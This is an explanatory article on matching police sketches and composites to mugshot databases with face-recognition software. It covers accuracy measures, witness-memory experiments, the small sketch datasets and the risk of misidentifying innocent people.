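# Matching police sketches to photographs with deep learning: training data, reported accuracy and the risks of police face identification

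## How a sketch is searched against a photo database

Sketch-to-photo face matching uses software to search a collection of photographs with a drawn or computer-assembled picture of a face. Police may use it when a witness saw an offender but no usable photograph exists. An artist or a software operator makes a likeness from the witness's description. A face-recognition system then compares the likeness with photographs the police already hold, usually mugshots from earlier arrests. An officer looks through the faces it ranks as most similar.

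Police have used hand-drawn likenesses since the nineteenth century, often showing them to the public to see if anyone recognised the face. Searching a photo database with a sketch is newer and technically difficult, because ordinary face recognition compares one photograph with another. *A Survey on Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (Ouyang, Hospedales and colleagues, 2014) groups sketch search with other tasks that match different kinds of image, such as infrared and ordinary photographs. A sketch has less detail than a photograph, and its proportions may be wrong in ways that simple resizing or rotation cannot correct.

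### From the witness to the candidate list

The process starts with an interview, which Lurigio (2020) describes in *Composite drawings in criminal investigations*. The artist first asks how long the witness saw the offender, from how far away and in what light, and whether anything blocked the view. The artist then shows the witness photographs of face shapes, eyes, noses, hair and ears. The witness picks the closest ones, the artist combines them into a first draft, and the two revise it until the witness accepts the likeness. That acceptance is usually the only check available, since the artist has never seen the face.

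Many agencies use software instead of, or alongside, an artist. A trained operator listens to the description and selects facial features from a stored set. Ouyang and colleagues repeat a figure from 2006 that 80% of law-enforcement agencies used such software, and Lurigio notes that few American agencies outside the largest departments employ a full-time artist. No stored set can cover the almost endless variety of real noses and jaws. A larger set costs more and takes longer to search, and it may still lack the right combination for an unusual face.

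The finished face becomes the probe, the image that someone submits to a face search. The system searches a gallery of photographs and returns a candidate list, the gallery faces ordered by their similarity to the probe. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), an evaluation by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, of the search software in the UK Police National Database, describes two settings that shape this list. The first is the number of faces to return, and the second is a threshold, the minimum similarity a face must reach to appear. The laboratory assumed lists of up to 200 faces for its test and noted that police lists may be somewhat shorter.

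A person then has to decide whether any of the candidates is worth pursuing. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contrasts this "investigation" mode with "lights out" identification, in which the system itself declares the result. Criminal investigations use human review, and in Britain more than one officer typically reviews the candidates. Police may follow up any candidate the reviewers pick out as an investigative lead, but may not treat it as an identification.

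Human reviewers make mistakes too. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), a large evaluation of face-search software, recommends giving reviewers high-resolution images and views from several angles. A sketch usually shows one view, with whatever detail the witness could supply.

Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the artist and witness could refine a sketch after looking at the similar photographs that a search retrieves. This might improve the drawing, but it might also damage the evidence by altering the witness's memory. Lurigio reports that some experts already worry that a completed composite can do this, and photographs of real faces seem at least as likely to.

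### Kinds of sketch

A forensic sketch is a face that an artist draws from a witness's description in a real case. A composite is a face that someone assembles with software by choosing or adjusting features. These are the images police have, but researchers have few that are paired with a confirmed photograph of the right person. Most studies have therefore relied on viewed sketches, which an artist or operator makes while looking at the person's photograph.

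A semi-forensic sketch falls between a viewed sketch and a forensic one. The artist looks at the photograph, puts it away and draws from memory. Software users can also work from memory. In *Face Sketch Matching via Coupled Deep Transform Learning* (2017), a user studied a photograph for a few minutes, waited 30 minutes and then built the composite. The word "composite" therefore refers only to the tool used to make the image, not to what its maker worked from. When judging a test, a composite made with the photograph in view counts as a viewed sketch.

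The difficulties included in a test depend on the kind of sketch used. The modality gap is the difference in appearance between a sketch and a photograph of the same face. The memory gap is the set of errors that arise because the witness forgot the face or could not describe it. In *ForgetMeNot*, Ouyang, Hospedales and colleagues treat forgetting and poor description as separate problems. This is useful in an experiment, but in a police search the same drawing contains errors from both.

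Viewed sketches involve the modality gap but not the memory gap. The 2014 survey by Ouyang and colleagues notes that nobody would need such a sketch in practice, because police who had the photograph would search with it. The survey defends work on viewed sketches as a step towards matching forensic ones. It treats accuracy on viewed sketches as an upper bound for forensic sketches, the result to expect if a witness remembered everything and described it perfectly. By the time *ForgetMeNot* was published, methods had reached 100% on the main viewed-sketch benchmark, and the paper considered that task solved but forensic matching unsolved. *CLIP4Sketch* (2024) still attributes the larger gap in forensic sketches to witness error and a lack of data.

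Even as an upper bound, a viewed-sketch score may be too high. In the standard datasets, the artist copies a photograph and the system then has to find that same photograph, so hairstyle, pose and expression carry over. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examined which parts of the image most influenced several matching networks and found that every network except the paper's own tended to rely on the forehead and hair, where a sketch and a photograph differ least. Hair is a much weaker clue in a real case, where the suspect's mugshot may be years old and show a different hairstyle.

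Semi-forensic sketches involve some forgetting because they are drawn from memory, but by a trained artist who had time to study a still picture. The artist doesn't interview a witness, so the sketch can't contain errors from a witness's description. In a real case, the victim may have only glimpsed a moving face in poor light, and according to *ForgetMeNot*, police rarely obtain a forensic sketch within the first day. Good results on semi-forensic sketches are therefore better evidence about police use than good results on viewed sketches, but they are still indirect.

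### How a network compares two faces

A modern face-recognition system first finds the face in an image and aligns it so that the eyes are in roughly the same place every time. A deep neural network, a program with millions of internal numbers adjusted by training on example faces, then turns the image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. The system does the same for each photograph in the database and searches by comparing the embeddings.

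*UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian test of photo recognition, uses a typical arrangement. The network takes a cropped face of 112 by 112 pixels and returns an embedding of 512 numbers. Its training pushed embeddings of the same person close together and embeddings of different people apart. Developers choose the embedding's length, and NIST found that the stored data for one face ranged from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes.

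To compare two embeddings, most systems use cosine similarity. One can picture each embedding as an arrow from a common starting point. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. Dividing by the lengths of the arrows makes the score depend only on their directions. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

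The search works the same way with two numbers per face as with 512. Suppose the sketch has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and the gallery holds photographs A at (0.8, 0.6), B at (0, 1) and C at (1, 0). Each embedding has length 1, so the denominator in the cosine similarity formula is 1 and can be ignored.

- Sketch and A: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96
- Sketch and B: 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.80
- Sketch and C: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60

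The candidate list reads A, B, C. If B is the person the witness saw, the true match is at rank 2 and a stranger is at rank 1. This happens because the sketch's embedding is closer to the stranger's than to B's, not because the system miscalculated. Using squared straight-line distance, another common measure of closeness, would not help. *ScoreShield* (2026) notes that it puts such embeddings in exactly the same order as cosine similarity, and here the squared distances are 0.08 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for C.

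The meaning of a similarity score depends on the network and the images, so 0.96 does not mean a 96% probability that the two images show the same person. A low score for B would not rule B out. NIST warns that low scores arise both from different faces and from poor images of the same face, and that the algorithms are not built to rule people out.

Grother says that a photograph search with a leading recent algorithm will succeed every time if the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality stays within the "capture envelope", his term for limits on such things as pose, lighting and blur. But training on photographs alone does not ensure that the embedding of a pencil sketch will be close to the right person's.

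### What the accuracy figures measure

Sketch studies most often report a rank-k rate, the share of probes whose true match is among the first k candidates, when every true match is in the gallery. If the right face comes first in 30 of 100 searches and second to tenth in another 25, the rank-1 rate is 30% and the rank-10 rate is 55%. A large k can make a system look strong, but if each person has one photograph in the gallery, a success at rank 50 means that the list of 50 also includes 49 other people. The measure also leaves out the match scores, so a weak match in first place counts as much as a strong one. However, a rank-1 rate alone can understate how useful a system is, because investigators are often willing to look at many candidates.

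Other studies report a true accept rate at a fixed false accept rate, which is measured on pairs of images rather than on searches. The tester sets a similarity threshold so that only a chosen share of different-person pairs passes, say one in 1,000, and then counts how many same-person pairs pass. If 70% do, the true accept rate is 70% at a false accept rate of 0.1%. The low false accept rate can mislead readers about database searches, because comparing one sketch with 10,000 mugshots would still produce about ten false matches.

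Rank-k rates come from closed-set tests, in which the person in the probe is always in the gallery. An open-set test also includes searches for people who are absent. According to NIST, many academic benchmarks include only closed-set searches, while real applications are almost always open-set. Its example of a true closed set is a cruise ship on which the system holds a photograph of every passenger. Police with a sketch of an unknown offender cannot tell whether that person has ever had a mugshot taken.

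Open-set tests need two error rates, one for each situation:

- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people absent from the gallery that still return a candidate above the threshold.
- The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people present in the gallery that fail to return them above the threshold. Where reviewers see only the top of the list, a true match further down also counts as a miss.

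The threshold trades one error against the other. The three-photograph gallery shows how, with the same sketch and the same similarities:

| Threshold | Faces returned | If B is the right person | If the right person is not in the gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | Found at rank 2 | False positive |
| 0.70 | A, B | Found at rank 2 | False positive |
| 0.90 | A | Missed | False positive |
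| 0.97 | Nobody | Missed | Correctly empty list |

A search with no similarity threshold returns a fixed number of candidates even when the person sought is not in the database. Its false positive identification rate is therefore 100%, however good the network is. NIST makes this point about investigative searches in general. The reviewer alone has to reject the wrong candidates.

The National Physical Laboratory measured the trade-off between false positives and missed matches using good photographs, which are far easier to match than any sketch. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a gallery of about 180,000 images, and with no threshold the right face came first in 3,510 of them. At a threshold of 0.9, the software returned no false positives in 3,914 searches for people who were not in the gallery, but it found only 91.9% of those who were.

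A threshold that suits photographs may not suit drawings. The laboratory cautions that the range of scores for right and wrong matches can shift with image quality, so police may have to adjust the threshold for each use. Grother shows that even a poor image, a photograph of only 32 by 24 pixels, can score highly against the wrong person. Whether sketches can do the same would need to be tested with forensic sketches of people known to be absent from the gallery as well as people who are in it.

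## Memory experiments: how much of a face survives in a sketch

Two kinds of experiment measure the memory gap. Computer-vision researchers have artists draw the same face under several conditions and check how often software finds the right photograph. Psychologists have volunteers build composites of a face from memory, then ask people who know that face to name it.

### One face, four drawings

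For *ForgetMeNot* (2016), Ouyang and colleagues collected 400 sketches of 100 people. They took the photographs from mugshots.com, a website that publishes police mugshots, and recruited more than 20 art students to serve as both artists and witnesses. One student made all four drawings of a given person:

- a viewed sketch
- a sketch from memory, one hour after looking at the photograph
- a sketch from memory, 24 hours after looking at it
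- an "unviewed" sketch, based on the description of a witness who had just looked at the photograph, which the artist had not yet seen

Because the same artist drew all four sketches, differences in drawing skill cannot explain why one kind matches better than another. The two sketches from memory are semi-forensic, while the unviewed one involves errors of description but almost no forgetting. Most police sketches involve both a description and a long delay, but none of these four does.

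The researchers turned each image into 5,952 numbers that record the direction and strength of edges in small patches of the face. These numbers are a hand-designed alternative to an embedding that a network learns. The researchers matched the sketches to photographs first by direct comparison, then with a model meant to correct the sketch. The rank-1 rates below are averages over 15 random selections of 32 test subjects from the 100.

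| Sketch | Direct comparison | With the correcting model |
|---|---|---|
| Viewed | 71.4% | 99.2% |
| One hour later | 51.6% | 96.6% |
| 24 hours later | 31.5% | 90.3% |
| Unviewed | 21.2% | 86.0% |

In direct comparison, the number of people correctly matched fell from about 23 of 32 with viewed sketches to about 7 with unviewed ones. Each person accounts for about three percentage points, and the direct-comparison rates typically varied by six or seven points from one random choice to another. Repeating the test 15 times makes the average more stable but adds no new faces or artists.

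The paper's unviewed sketches involved hardly any forgetting, yet they matched ten points worse than those drawn after a day. Describing a face therefore seems to lose at least as much information as forgetting does, though the paper treats forgetting as the main problem. A crime victim would probably describe the face less well than these art students did.

### Correcting errors that recur across witnesses

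The correcting model learned from the other 68 people. It learned ten tasks together so that learning one could improve its predictions on the others. In one task, it predicted the one-hour sketch of a face from the 24-hour sketch. In others, it predicted a viewed sketch from a one-hour sketch, or a photograph from an unviewed sketch. The method, Gaussian process regression, predicts each of the 5,952 numbers from similar training examples and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

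To search a gallery, the model predicts what the photograph should look like and calculates a distance to each mugshot:

distance = Σₖ (xₖ − μₖ)² / σₖ²

Here xₖ is the kth number for the mugshot, μₖ is the model's prediction of that number and σₖ² is the variance, which measures the prediction's uncertainty. The search ranks the mugshot with the smallest distance first. A difference of 0.2 between xₖ and μₖ adds 4 to the distance where σₖ is 0.1, but only 0.25 where σₖ is 0.4, so details that the model cannot predict well have little effect on the ranking.

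About half of the improvement on 24-hour sketches came from this weighting. Correcting the numbers alone raised the rank-1 rate from 31.5% to 60.1%, and including the uncertainties raised it to 90.3%. The model's uncertainty was lowest for the eyes, mouth, hair and chin. It gave less weight to the forehead and cheeks, where a drawing shows little of the skin's texture.

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that people forget faces in partly predictable ways. With 68 training faces and a method that handles each number separately, the model could learn only fairly simple patterns, such as a feature that artists tend to draw too large after a day. Some of these patterns may have been drawing habits rather than effects of forgetting. No one's face was in both the training and test sets, but the same artists almost certainly were, because 20-odd students drew all 100 faces.

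Even a much better model could not recover a detail that the witness left out. Suppose a witness never mentions a scar, and the rest of the description fits two men, only one of whom has the scar. The sketch would be the same whichever man the witness saw, so a matcher would return the same list of candidates. Consistent errors are easier to correct. If witnesses generally make eyes 5% too large, a model can learn to shrink them. But if one witness makes them 10% too large and the next 10% too small, the average correction is zero and both errors remain.

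To see whether the patterns extended beyond the art students, the researchers applied the model to 195 forensic sketches paired with photographs. In a third of the pairs, covering 65 people, comparing the sketches directly with the photographs ranked the right photograph first for 9% of people. The model trained to turn 24-hour sketches into one-hour sketches raised this to 78%. Different artists had drawn the forensic sketches, so the model had learned something more general than the students' habits. Using separate models to correct for description, delay and modality in turn reached only 13%, probably because each step added its own errors.

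The 78% came from a test without a large gallery. When the researchers added 10,030 mugshots, the same model put the right photograph first for 33% of sketches, or 38% when it also compared software-detected facial attributes. These percentages cover only 49 sketches classed as good quality, so 38% means about 19 people. Extending the candidate list to 50 faces raised the rate to 45%, or about three more people, so a longer list rarely helped when the first candidate was wrong.

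The paper reports the results for all 195 sketches only as a curve. For two poor sketches shown as examples, the true matches ranked 1,592nd and 1,800th, far beyond any list an officer would review. Police could not set such sketches aside, because nobody can judge a likeness without knowing what the offender looks like.

### How often people can name a composite

In the psychological experiments, people do the matching. A volunteer studies a photograph or video of someone they don't know, such as a footballer or soap-opera character, and later builds a composite with a trained operator. Other volunteers who already know the person then try to name the face in the composite. Afterwards, the researchers show these volunteers the real photographs and discard their answers about anyone they don't recognise.

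A naming rate is not comparable to a rank-1 rate. A football fan has seen a player's face from many angles and chooses among a limited number of players, whereas a search system may have one mugshot of the right person among thousands of strangers. But naming does test whether a composite preserves enough of a face to identify someone.

In the first experiment in *The impact of forensic delay* (Portch, Brown and colleagues, 2025), 40 students used PRO-fit to build composites of footballers, each after one of four delays. PRO-fit is a "feature" system, in which the witness chooses eyes, noses and other parts separately. Another 40 people tried to name the footballers from the composites.

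| Delay before building the composite | Correct name | Wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3–4 hours | 12.4% | 26.8% |
| 2 days | 9.0% | 34.0% |
| 1 week | 3.1% | 53.6% |

Each row is based on ten composites, and the 3.1% is three correct answers out of 97. More than half of the loss happened in the first few hours. After a week, the composites resembled other footballers more often than the intended one. In a database search, the same kind of error would rank strangers higher on the candidate list.

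A second recent experiment supports the view that most of the loss happens early. In *The Value of Whole-Face Procedures*, Frowd, Portch and colleagues (2025) had 96 people watch a short clip from the soap opera *EastEnders* and build a PRO-fit composite either 3–4 hours or two days later. Regular viewers of the show named only 12.2% of the composites correctly. The longer delay made no reliable difference overall, and neither did telling people beforehand to study the face.

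People asked to describe someone they have just seen also give few details, between four and five on average, according to research that Frowd and colleagues review. The number of accurate details falls over an hour, a day and a week. The ability to recognise a face lasts longer, with little further decline between two days and a month. A witness may therefore still recognise an offender they can no longer describe well enough for an artist to draw.

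### Whole-face systems and better interviews

Evolutionary composite systems rely on recognition more than description. The witness looks at a set of complete faces and picks those most like the offender. The software combines the chosen faces' characteristics to produce a new set, and the witness chooses again. After several rounds, the witness can adjust the resulting face, for instance by making it look older.

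Frowd, Erickson and colleagues (2015), in *A Decade of Evolving Composite Techniques*, pooled 23 studies of EvoFIT, an evolving composite system, along with feature systems and artists' sketches. Across the studies, 432 people built composites and 637 tried to name them, giving 6,464 answers. Adjusted for differences between the studies, the estimated rate of correct naming was 56.0% for EvoFIT, 21.7% for sketches and 14.7% for feature systems.

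The 56% is higher than a police force should expect. In the individual experiments with a delay of a day or more, people correctly named between 17.6% and 53.8% of EvoFIT composites. Feature systems still did much worse, at 0% to 11.3% after two days. The evidence on sketches comes from only four studies and three artists. One of the four, *Contemporary composite techniques* (Frowd et al., 2005), compared several methods two days after volunteers had studied a celebrity's photograph for a minute. People named 6.9% of the artist's sketches and no more than 1.5% of the composites from either British feature system, E-FIT or PRO-fit.

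Choosing whole faces did not help by itself. Frowd, Hancock and Carson's *EvoFIT* reports that people named 10% of the composites made with an early version of the system, compared with 17% for E-FIT. A later version hid the hair and ears until the witness had finished the inner part of the face. Witnesses pay a lot of attention to a stranger's hair, but people who know someone rely more on the eyes, nose and mouth. In one study, hiding the outer features instead of blurring them raised correct naming from 23.4% to 45.9%.

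The advantage needs independent confirmation. Charlie Frowd and Peter Hancock, who helped develop EvoFIT, also worked on the meta-analysis, and all 23 studies came from four British universities, three of which had members on the team. A whole-face composite that people recognise easily may still be hard for a face-recognition network to match, since the network may rely on different parts of the face.

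Changing the interview can help without new software. In a "holistic" interview, the witness first describes the face, then thinks silently for a minute about the personality it suggests and rates it on qualities such as honesty or friendliness. This is meant to make the witness think of the face as a whole before building it. Across seven comparisons in the meta-analysis by Frowd and colleagues, the estimated naming rate rose from 19.0% to 37.4%, but the *EastEnders* experiment found no reliable overall benefit. The holistic interview helped there only when witnesses built the composite within 3–4 hours and the namers viewed it from the side, which makes the face look longer and thinner. Under those conditions, naming rose from 9.9% to 21.3%.

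Early written notes produced a larger gain. In their second experiment, Portch and colleagues asked half of 40 witnesses to write a description of the face 3–4 hours after seeing it, without an interviewer. All 40 built PRO-fit composites the next day. People correctly named 47% of the composites from witnesses who had written a description and 25% of the others. The rate was 54% when witnesses had both written a description and been given the holistic interview, and 20% when they had done neither. The early description probably strengthens the memory before most of it fades, which later image processing cannot do.

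These experiments did not test whether a composite that people can name also works better in a database search. Ouyang and colleagues did search their mugshot gallery with 51 composites. Direct comparison ranked the right photograph first for 6%, and their correcting model raised this to 14%, about seven people. They describe the composites as forensic but cite the 2015 meta-analysis as their source. Since that analysis covers composites made by laboratory volunteers, the 51 may not come from real cases.

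### Whether making a composite changes the witness's memory

If a sketch search produces a suspect, police may ask the same witness to pick that person from a line-up. A 2005 study by Wells and colleagues is the best-known evidence that building a composite can harm this later identification. In its first experiment, 84% of people who had not built a composite later picked the right person, compared with 10% of those who had.

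Later research has not confirmed this. Tredoux, Sporer and colleagues (2021), in *Does constructing a facial composite affect eyewitness memory?*, pooled 23 studies with 2,276 participants and found no significant harm. When they excluded the two experiments by Wells and colleagues as outliers, the odds of picking the right person were almost identical whether or not the witness had built a composite (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.40). Including those experiments lowered the odds ratio to 0.67, but the interval of 0.41 to 1.11 was still compatible with no effect.

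Statistical tests for outliers are, by themselves, a weak reason to leave out the most alarming result. A better reason comes from another of the pooled studies, an unpublished experiment by Maskow and colleagues that used the same composite system, the same three-minute exposure and almost the same delays as the first Wells experiment. In the Maskow experiment, 98% of those who had built a composite picked the right person, as did 100% of those who had not built one.

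The pooled result does not rule out a moderate effect. If 66% of witnesses would normally pick the right person, the lower end of the narrower interval corresponds to about 59% doing so. The typical witness in these studies also built the composite only eight minutes after seeing the face, when memory was still fresh. Whole-face systems do not appear to pose a special risk. *Advances in Facial Composite Technology* compared the feature-based E-FIT and the whole-face EFIT-V with a verbal description alone and found that neither system helped or harmed later identification.

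Tredoux and colleagues did not pool the studies of people who see another witness's composite, because the studies were too inconsistent. They also warn that even if the witness's memory is intact, police may arrest an innocent person because that person resembles the composite. This appears to have happened to Kirk Bloodsworth, an American who spent nine years in prison for a child's murder before he was exonerated. A database search could turn up more such resemblances, because it looks through thousands of faces for the ones most like the sketch. If police then put one of those people in a line-up, the witness may choose them because of the same resemblance.

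## The paired sketch and photo datasets and why they are small

The art students drew 100 people, a normal number in this field. Researchers need both a sketch and a photograph of each person to train or test a matching system. They have reused much the same dozen or so collections for years, and most contain between 50 and 1,200 people.

### What the datasets contain

The best-known collection is the CUHK (Chinese University of Hong Kong) Face Sketch Database, or CUFS. According to *Facial-Sketch Synthesis* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2021), one artist drew all 606 faces from frontal photographs with normal lighting, a neutral expression and a plain background. Its extension, CUFSF, contains drawings of 1,194 people from FERET, an American collection of face photographs. The lighting in those photographs varies and the artist exaggerated the shapes of the faces, so matching is harder.

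Composites were even scarcer until Galea (2018) described the UoM-SGFS dataset in *Face Photo-Sketch Recognition using Deeply-Learned and Engineered Features*. An operator trained by a police forensic scientist used EFIT-V to build composites of 600 people. Each person has two versions, one made in as few steps as possible and one retouched to look more like the photograph. The operator could see the photograph but deliberately distorted the faces, and often changed or left out jewellery and hats to imitate a witness's lapses of memory. These invented errors make the test harder but may not resemble the ones witnesses make.

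Artists drew the WildSketch sketches on an electronic tablet that showed the photograph as a reference layer, so they could follow its outlines almost exactly (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *Unconstrained Face Sketch Synthesis via Perception-Adaptive Network and A New Benchmark*). In older datasets, the artists worked on paper, and their drawings usually did not line up with the photographs.

Datasets of real forensic sketches are much smaller. Peng, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *Graphical Representation for Heterogeneous Face Recognition*, gathered 168 sketches from the forensic artists Lois Gibson and Karen Taylor and from the internet. Galea had 47 from another collection, PRIP-HDC. The IIIT-D database, from a university in Delhi, has 190, along with viewed and semi-forensic sketches.

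| Dataset | People | Who made the sketches, and how | Did the maker see the photo? | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUFS | 606 | One artist, by hand | Yes | Public |
| CUFSF | 1,194 | An artist, by hand | Yes | Public |
| PRIP-VSGC | 123 | An Asian operator, with Identi-Kit | Yes | Public, but only the Identi-Kit composites |
| e-PRIP | The same 123 | An Indian operator, with FACES | Yes | Public |
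| UoM-SGFS | 600 | One trained operator, with EFIT-V | Yes | Researchers, on request |
| IIIT-D viewed | 238 | A professional artist, by hand | Yes | Researchers |
| IIIT-D semi-forensic | 140 | An artist, by hand | Before drawing | Researchers |
| IIIT-D forensic | 190 | Forensic artists, by hand | No | Researchers |
| IIIT-D CSA | 150 | Software users, with FACES | 30 minutes before | Public |
| TUFTS | 112 | Software | Unclear | Public |
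| FS2K | 2,104 | Professional artists, in three styles | Yes | Public |
| WildSketch | About 800 | Artists, on a tablet | Yes | Public |
| PRIP-HDC | 47 | Forensic artists, by hand | No | Some researchers |
| Peng and colleagues' collection | 168 | Forensic artists, by hand | No | Its compilers |

It is not entirely clear whether IIIT-D is public. Fan and colleagues list it as not public, while Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Data Trials and Task Barriers*, call its viewed sketches public. Several outside teams have used the dataset.

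The largest recent datasets are among the least like police work. Fan and colleagues created FS2K, and Nie and colleagues created WildSketch, mainly for software that turns photographs into drawings, which has uses in entertainment as well as policing. Drawings that closely copy the photographs suit that purpose, but they are less useful for testing a police search because they lack even the ordinary errors of proportion that an artist makes while looking at a face.

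CSA is small but more realistic in that it lets researchers simulate a search with an outdated mugshot. According to *Face Sketch Matching via Coupled Deep Transform Learning*, each composite comes with photographs of the same person at younger and older ages, some decades apart.

Adding up the rows would also overstate how many faces researchers have. CUFS, PRIP-VSGC and e-PRIP share 123 people, whose photographs come from the AR collection, while CUFSF and UoM-SGFS both use FERET. If a developer trains a system on CUFS and tests it on PRIP-VSGC, the system may already have learned the faces in the test. Peng and colleagues avoided this by leaving the AR faces out of the material they used to prepare their PRIP-VSGC test. WildSketch carries a similar risk because its subjects are celebrities, and developers often train photo networks on celebrity pictures from the internet.

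New projects still depend on the old drawings. Liu and colleagues announced a benchmark with 13,942 identities in May 2026, but most of these identities are people photographed at full length or faces that software turned into sketches. Its real drawings of faces come from CUFSF and the viewed part of IIIT-D, which together cover 1,432 people. Neither contains a sketch made from a witness's description.

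### Why real pairs are scarce

Forensic sketches belong to criminal cases, whose files contain private information about victims, witnesses and suspects. Galea names privacy as the reason so few sketches are available, and Fan and colleagues note that researchers usually have to get them from law enforcement.

A sketch is useful for training or testing only if someone knows whose face it shows, and in an unsolved case nobody does. The mugshots in PRIP-HDC, for example, became available only after the suspects had been identified. Full access to police files would therefore not solve the shortage of paired sketches and photos.

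Researchers can commission new sketches, but the work is slow. They can collect photographs in bulk with a search engine and have people with little training label them, whereas each sketch needs a skilled artist, who may spend hours on it. Fan and colleagues took a year to create the 2,104 pairs in FS2K, or about 40 a week, even though the artists could work from photographs. Sketches based on descriptions would also need a witness and an interview for each face.

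Requiring a solved case reduces the number of pairs and probably also makes the sketches in the datasets better than the average police sketch. If a drawing looks like the offender, someone is more likely to recognise it and call the police, which makes the case more likely to be solved and produce a pair. Misleading drawings tend to be left out because their cases remain unsolved.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a police force has 100 sketches, of which 30 are good likenesses and 70 are poor. It identifies the suspect in half of the cases with a good sketch and a tenth of those with a poor one. Researchers would receive 15 good pairs and 7 poor ones, so good sketches would make up 68% of the dataset but only 30% of the force's sketches. If a system finds the right photograph for 60% of good sketches and 5% of poor ones, it would score 42.5% on the dataset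 but 21.5% on all 100 sketches, even if every offender had a mugshot in the gallery.

The real bias could be much smaller. Police may identify a suspect from fingerprints, DNA or an informant, in which case the quality of the sketch makes little difference to whether the case is solved. To measure the bias, researchers would need to know how police identified each person in the dataset.

Artists who publish examples of their work have good reason to choose striking likenesses, so the 168 sketches that Peng and colleagues gathered from artists may be better than the average sketch from a solved case. Other researchers could have found the same published images, so the forensic collections may not be independent of one another.

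The photograph in a pair may also show the wrong person, because it shows whoever the police identified, and they are sometimes mistaken. For example, a dataset compiled before Kirk Bloodsworth's exoneration could have listed him as the correct match, and a system that ranked him first would have received credit for a wrong identification.

### One sketch per person makes training harder

VGG-Face, a photo-recognition network from 2015, was trained on 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 people. The sketch datasets together cover more people, roughly 5,000, but most have only one sketch and one photograph of each person. VGG-Face had about 1,000 photographs of each person, with different expressions, poses and lighting.

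With so few examples, a network is likely to overfit, learning peculiarities of its training images that do not help with new ones. Suppose an artist draws a man's nose slightly crooked. If that is the only sketch of him, the network cannot distinguish the artist's slip from a real feature of his face. It can match the training pair perfectly by memorising the crooked nose, which will not help it find anyone else. If it had a dozen sketches of him by different artists, it could learn that the nose varies between drawings and give it less weight.

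Modern networks are large enough to memorise their training images easily. Galea and Farrugia (2018), in *Matching Software-Generated Sketches to Face Photographs With a Very Deep CNN*, fine-tuned VGG-Face on 450 people from UoM-SGFS. The original training set had 900 images. One layer of the network connects 25,088 numbers to 4,096 others, so it alone has about 103 million adjustable weights. Starting from a network that already recognises photographs reduces the risk of memorisation, because the weights need only small changes, but doesn't remove it.

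Developers of photo systems often enlarge a small training set by randomly cropping the images and flipping them left to right. Galea and Farrugia found that this was not enough for sketches. This is probably because a flipped sketch still contains every error in the original. More recent projects generate additional sketches with software. Liu and colleagues use these only for training.

When one artist draws a whole dataset, as with CUFS, a network may also learn that artist's way of shading a cheek or outlining a jaw. For the VIPSL dataset, five artists with different styles each drew the same 200 people, which should help a network separate the face from the style. However, Fan and colleagues list VIPSL as not public, and all five artists drew while looking at the photograph.

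### Few people make a test score uncertain

A small test set causes a separate problem, which would remain even if the network had been trained perfectly. The people in a test are a sample, and another sample of the same size would give a different score. For a score p measured on n people, the usual approximation to the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

*CLIP4Sketch* reports a true accept rate of 58.8% on 72 people from IIIT-D, at a false accept rate of 0.1%. Rounding the score to 59% gives:

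margin = 1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41 / 72) ≈ 0.11

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 70%. The same network had scored 55.8% before it was fine-tuned on generated sketches. The three-point difference is about two people out of 72, too few to show that the fine-tuning helped on this dataset.

The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people tested, so halving it takes four times as many people. A test with 288 people would still have a margin of nearly 6 percentage points, and one with 1,000 would have a margin of about 3. Every collection of real forensic sketches covers far fewer than 288 people.

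It is also unclear which sketches the test of 72 people used. *CLIP4Sketch* describes them as forensic and semi-forensic. However, Liu and colleagues report that the viewed part of IIIT-D includes 72 pairs with photographs of the institute's students and staff. This may be a coincidence, but if the test used those pairs, the 59% is weak evidence of accuracy on witness sketches.

Published margins of error can be far too narrow. Peng and colleagues found the right photograph among the first 50 candidates for 51.22% of the composites in PRIP-VSGC, and reported a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus zero. They explain that the training and test sets were fixed, so repeated runs did not vary. But the score came from only 123 people, 63 of whom the system found, and the margin from sampling error for a group that size is about 9 percentage points.

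The test set did vary for the real forensic sketches. Each of ten rounds used 112 randomly chosen people for training and the other 56 for testing. The average rank-50 rate was 31.96%, with a stated margin of 0.41 points. As with the art students' sketches, repeating the test added no new faces. Even if all 168 people appeared in a test at some point, the margin for a new group of suspects would be about 7 points.

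PRIP-HDC has only 47 sketches, so a single match or miss changes the accuracy by about two percentage points. Galea considered percentages too unreliable for so small a set and compared the rank of each suspect's photograph instead. He used all 47 sketches for testing and none for training.

Most researchers have to divide a dataset between the two, and they do it differently:

- For CUFS, Fan and colleagues list 306 people for training and 300 for testing, but note that other studies used 268 and 338.
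- For CUFSF, they list 500 and 694, while Nie and colleagues list 250 and 944.
- For UoM-SGFS, Galea and Farrugia used 450 and 150.
- For PRIP-VSGC and e-PRIP, they followed an earlier study's split of 48 and 75.

The number of people used for training and testing affects the score. A system that trains on 500 people has an advantage over one that trains on 250, and if the gallery contains only the test subjects, a smaller test is easier. A list of ten candidates picked at random would include the right person 13% of the time in a gallery of 75 people, but only 1.4% of the time in a gallery of 694. Two papers can therefore report different results on the same dataset, such as CUFSF, even if neither method is better.

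### The person who makes the sketches matters too

The margin of error allows for chance in which people were chosen, but not in which artist or operator was. If one operator makes every composite in a dataset, adding more faces gives a more precise estimate of how well a system matches that operator's work, but little information about how well it matches anyone else's.

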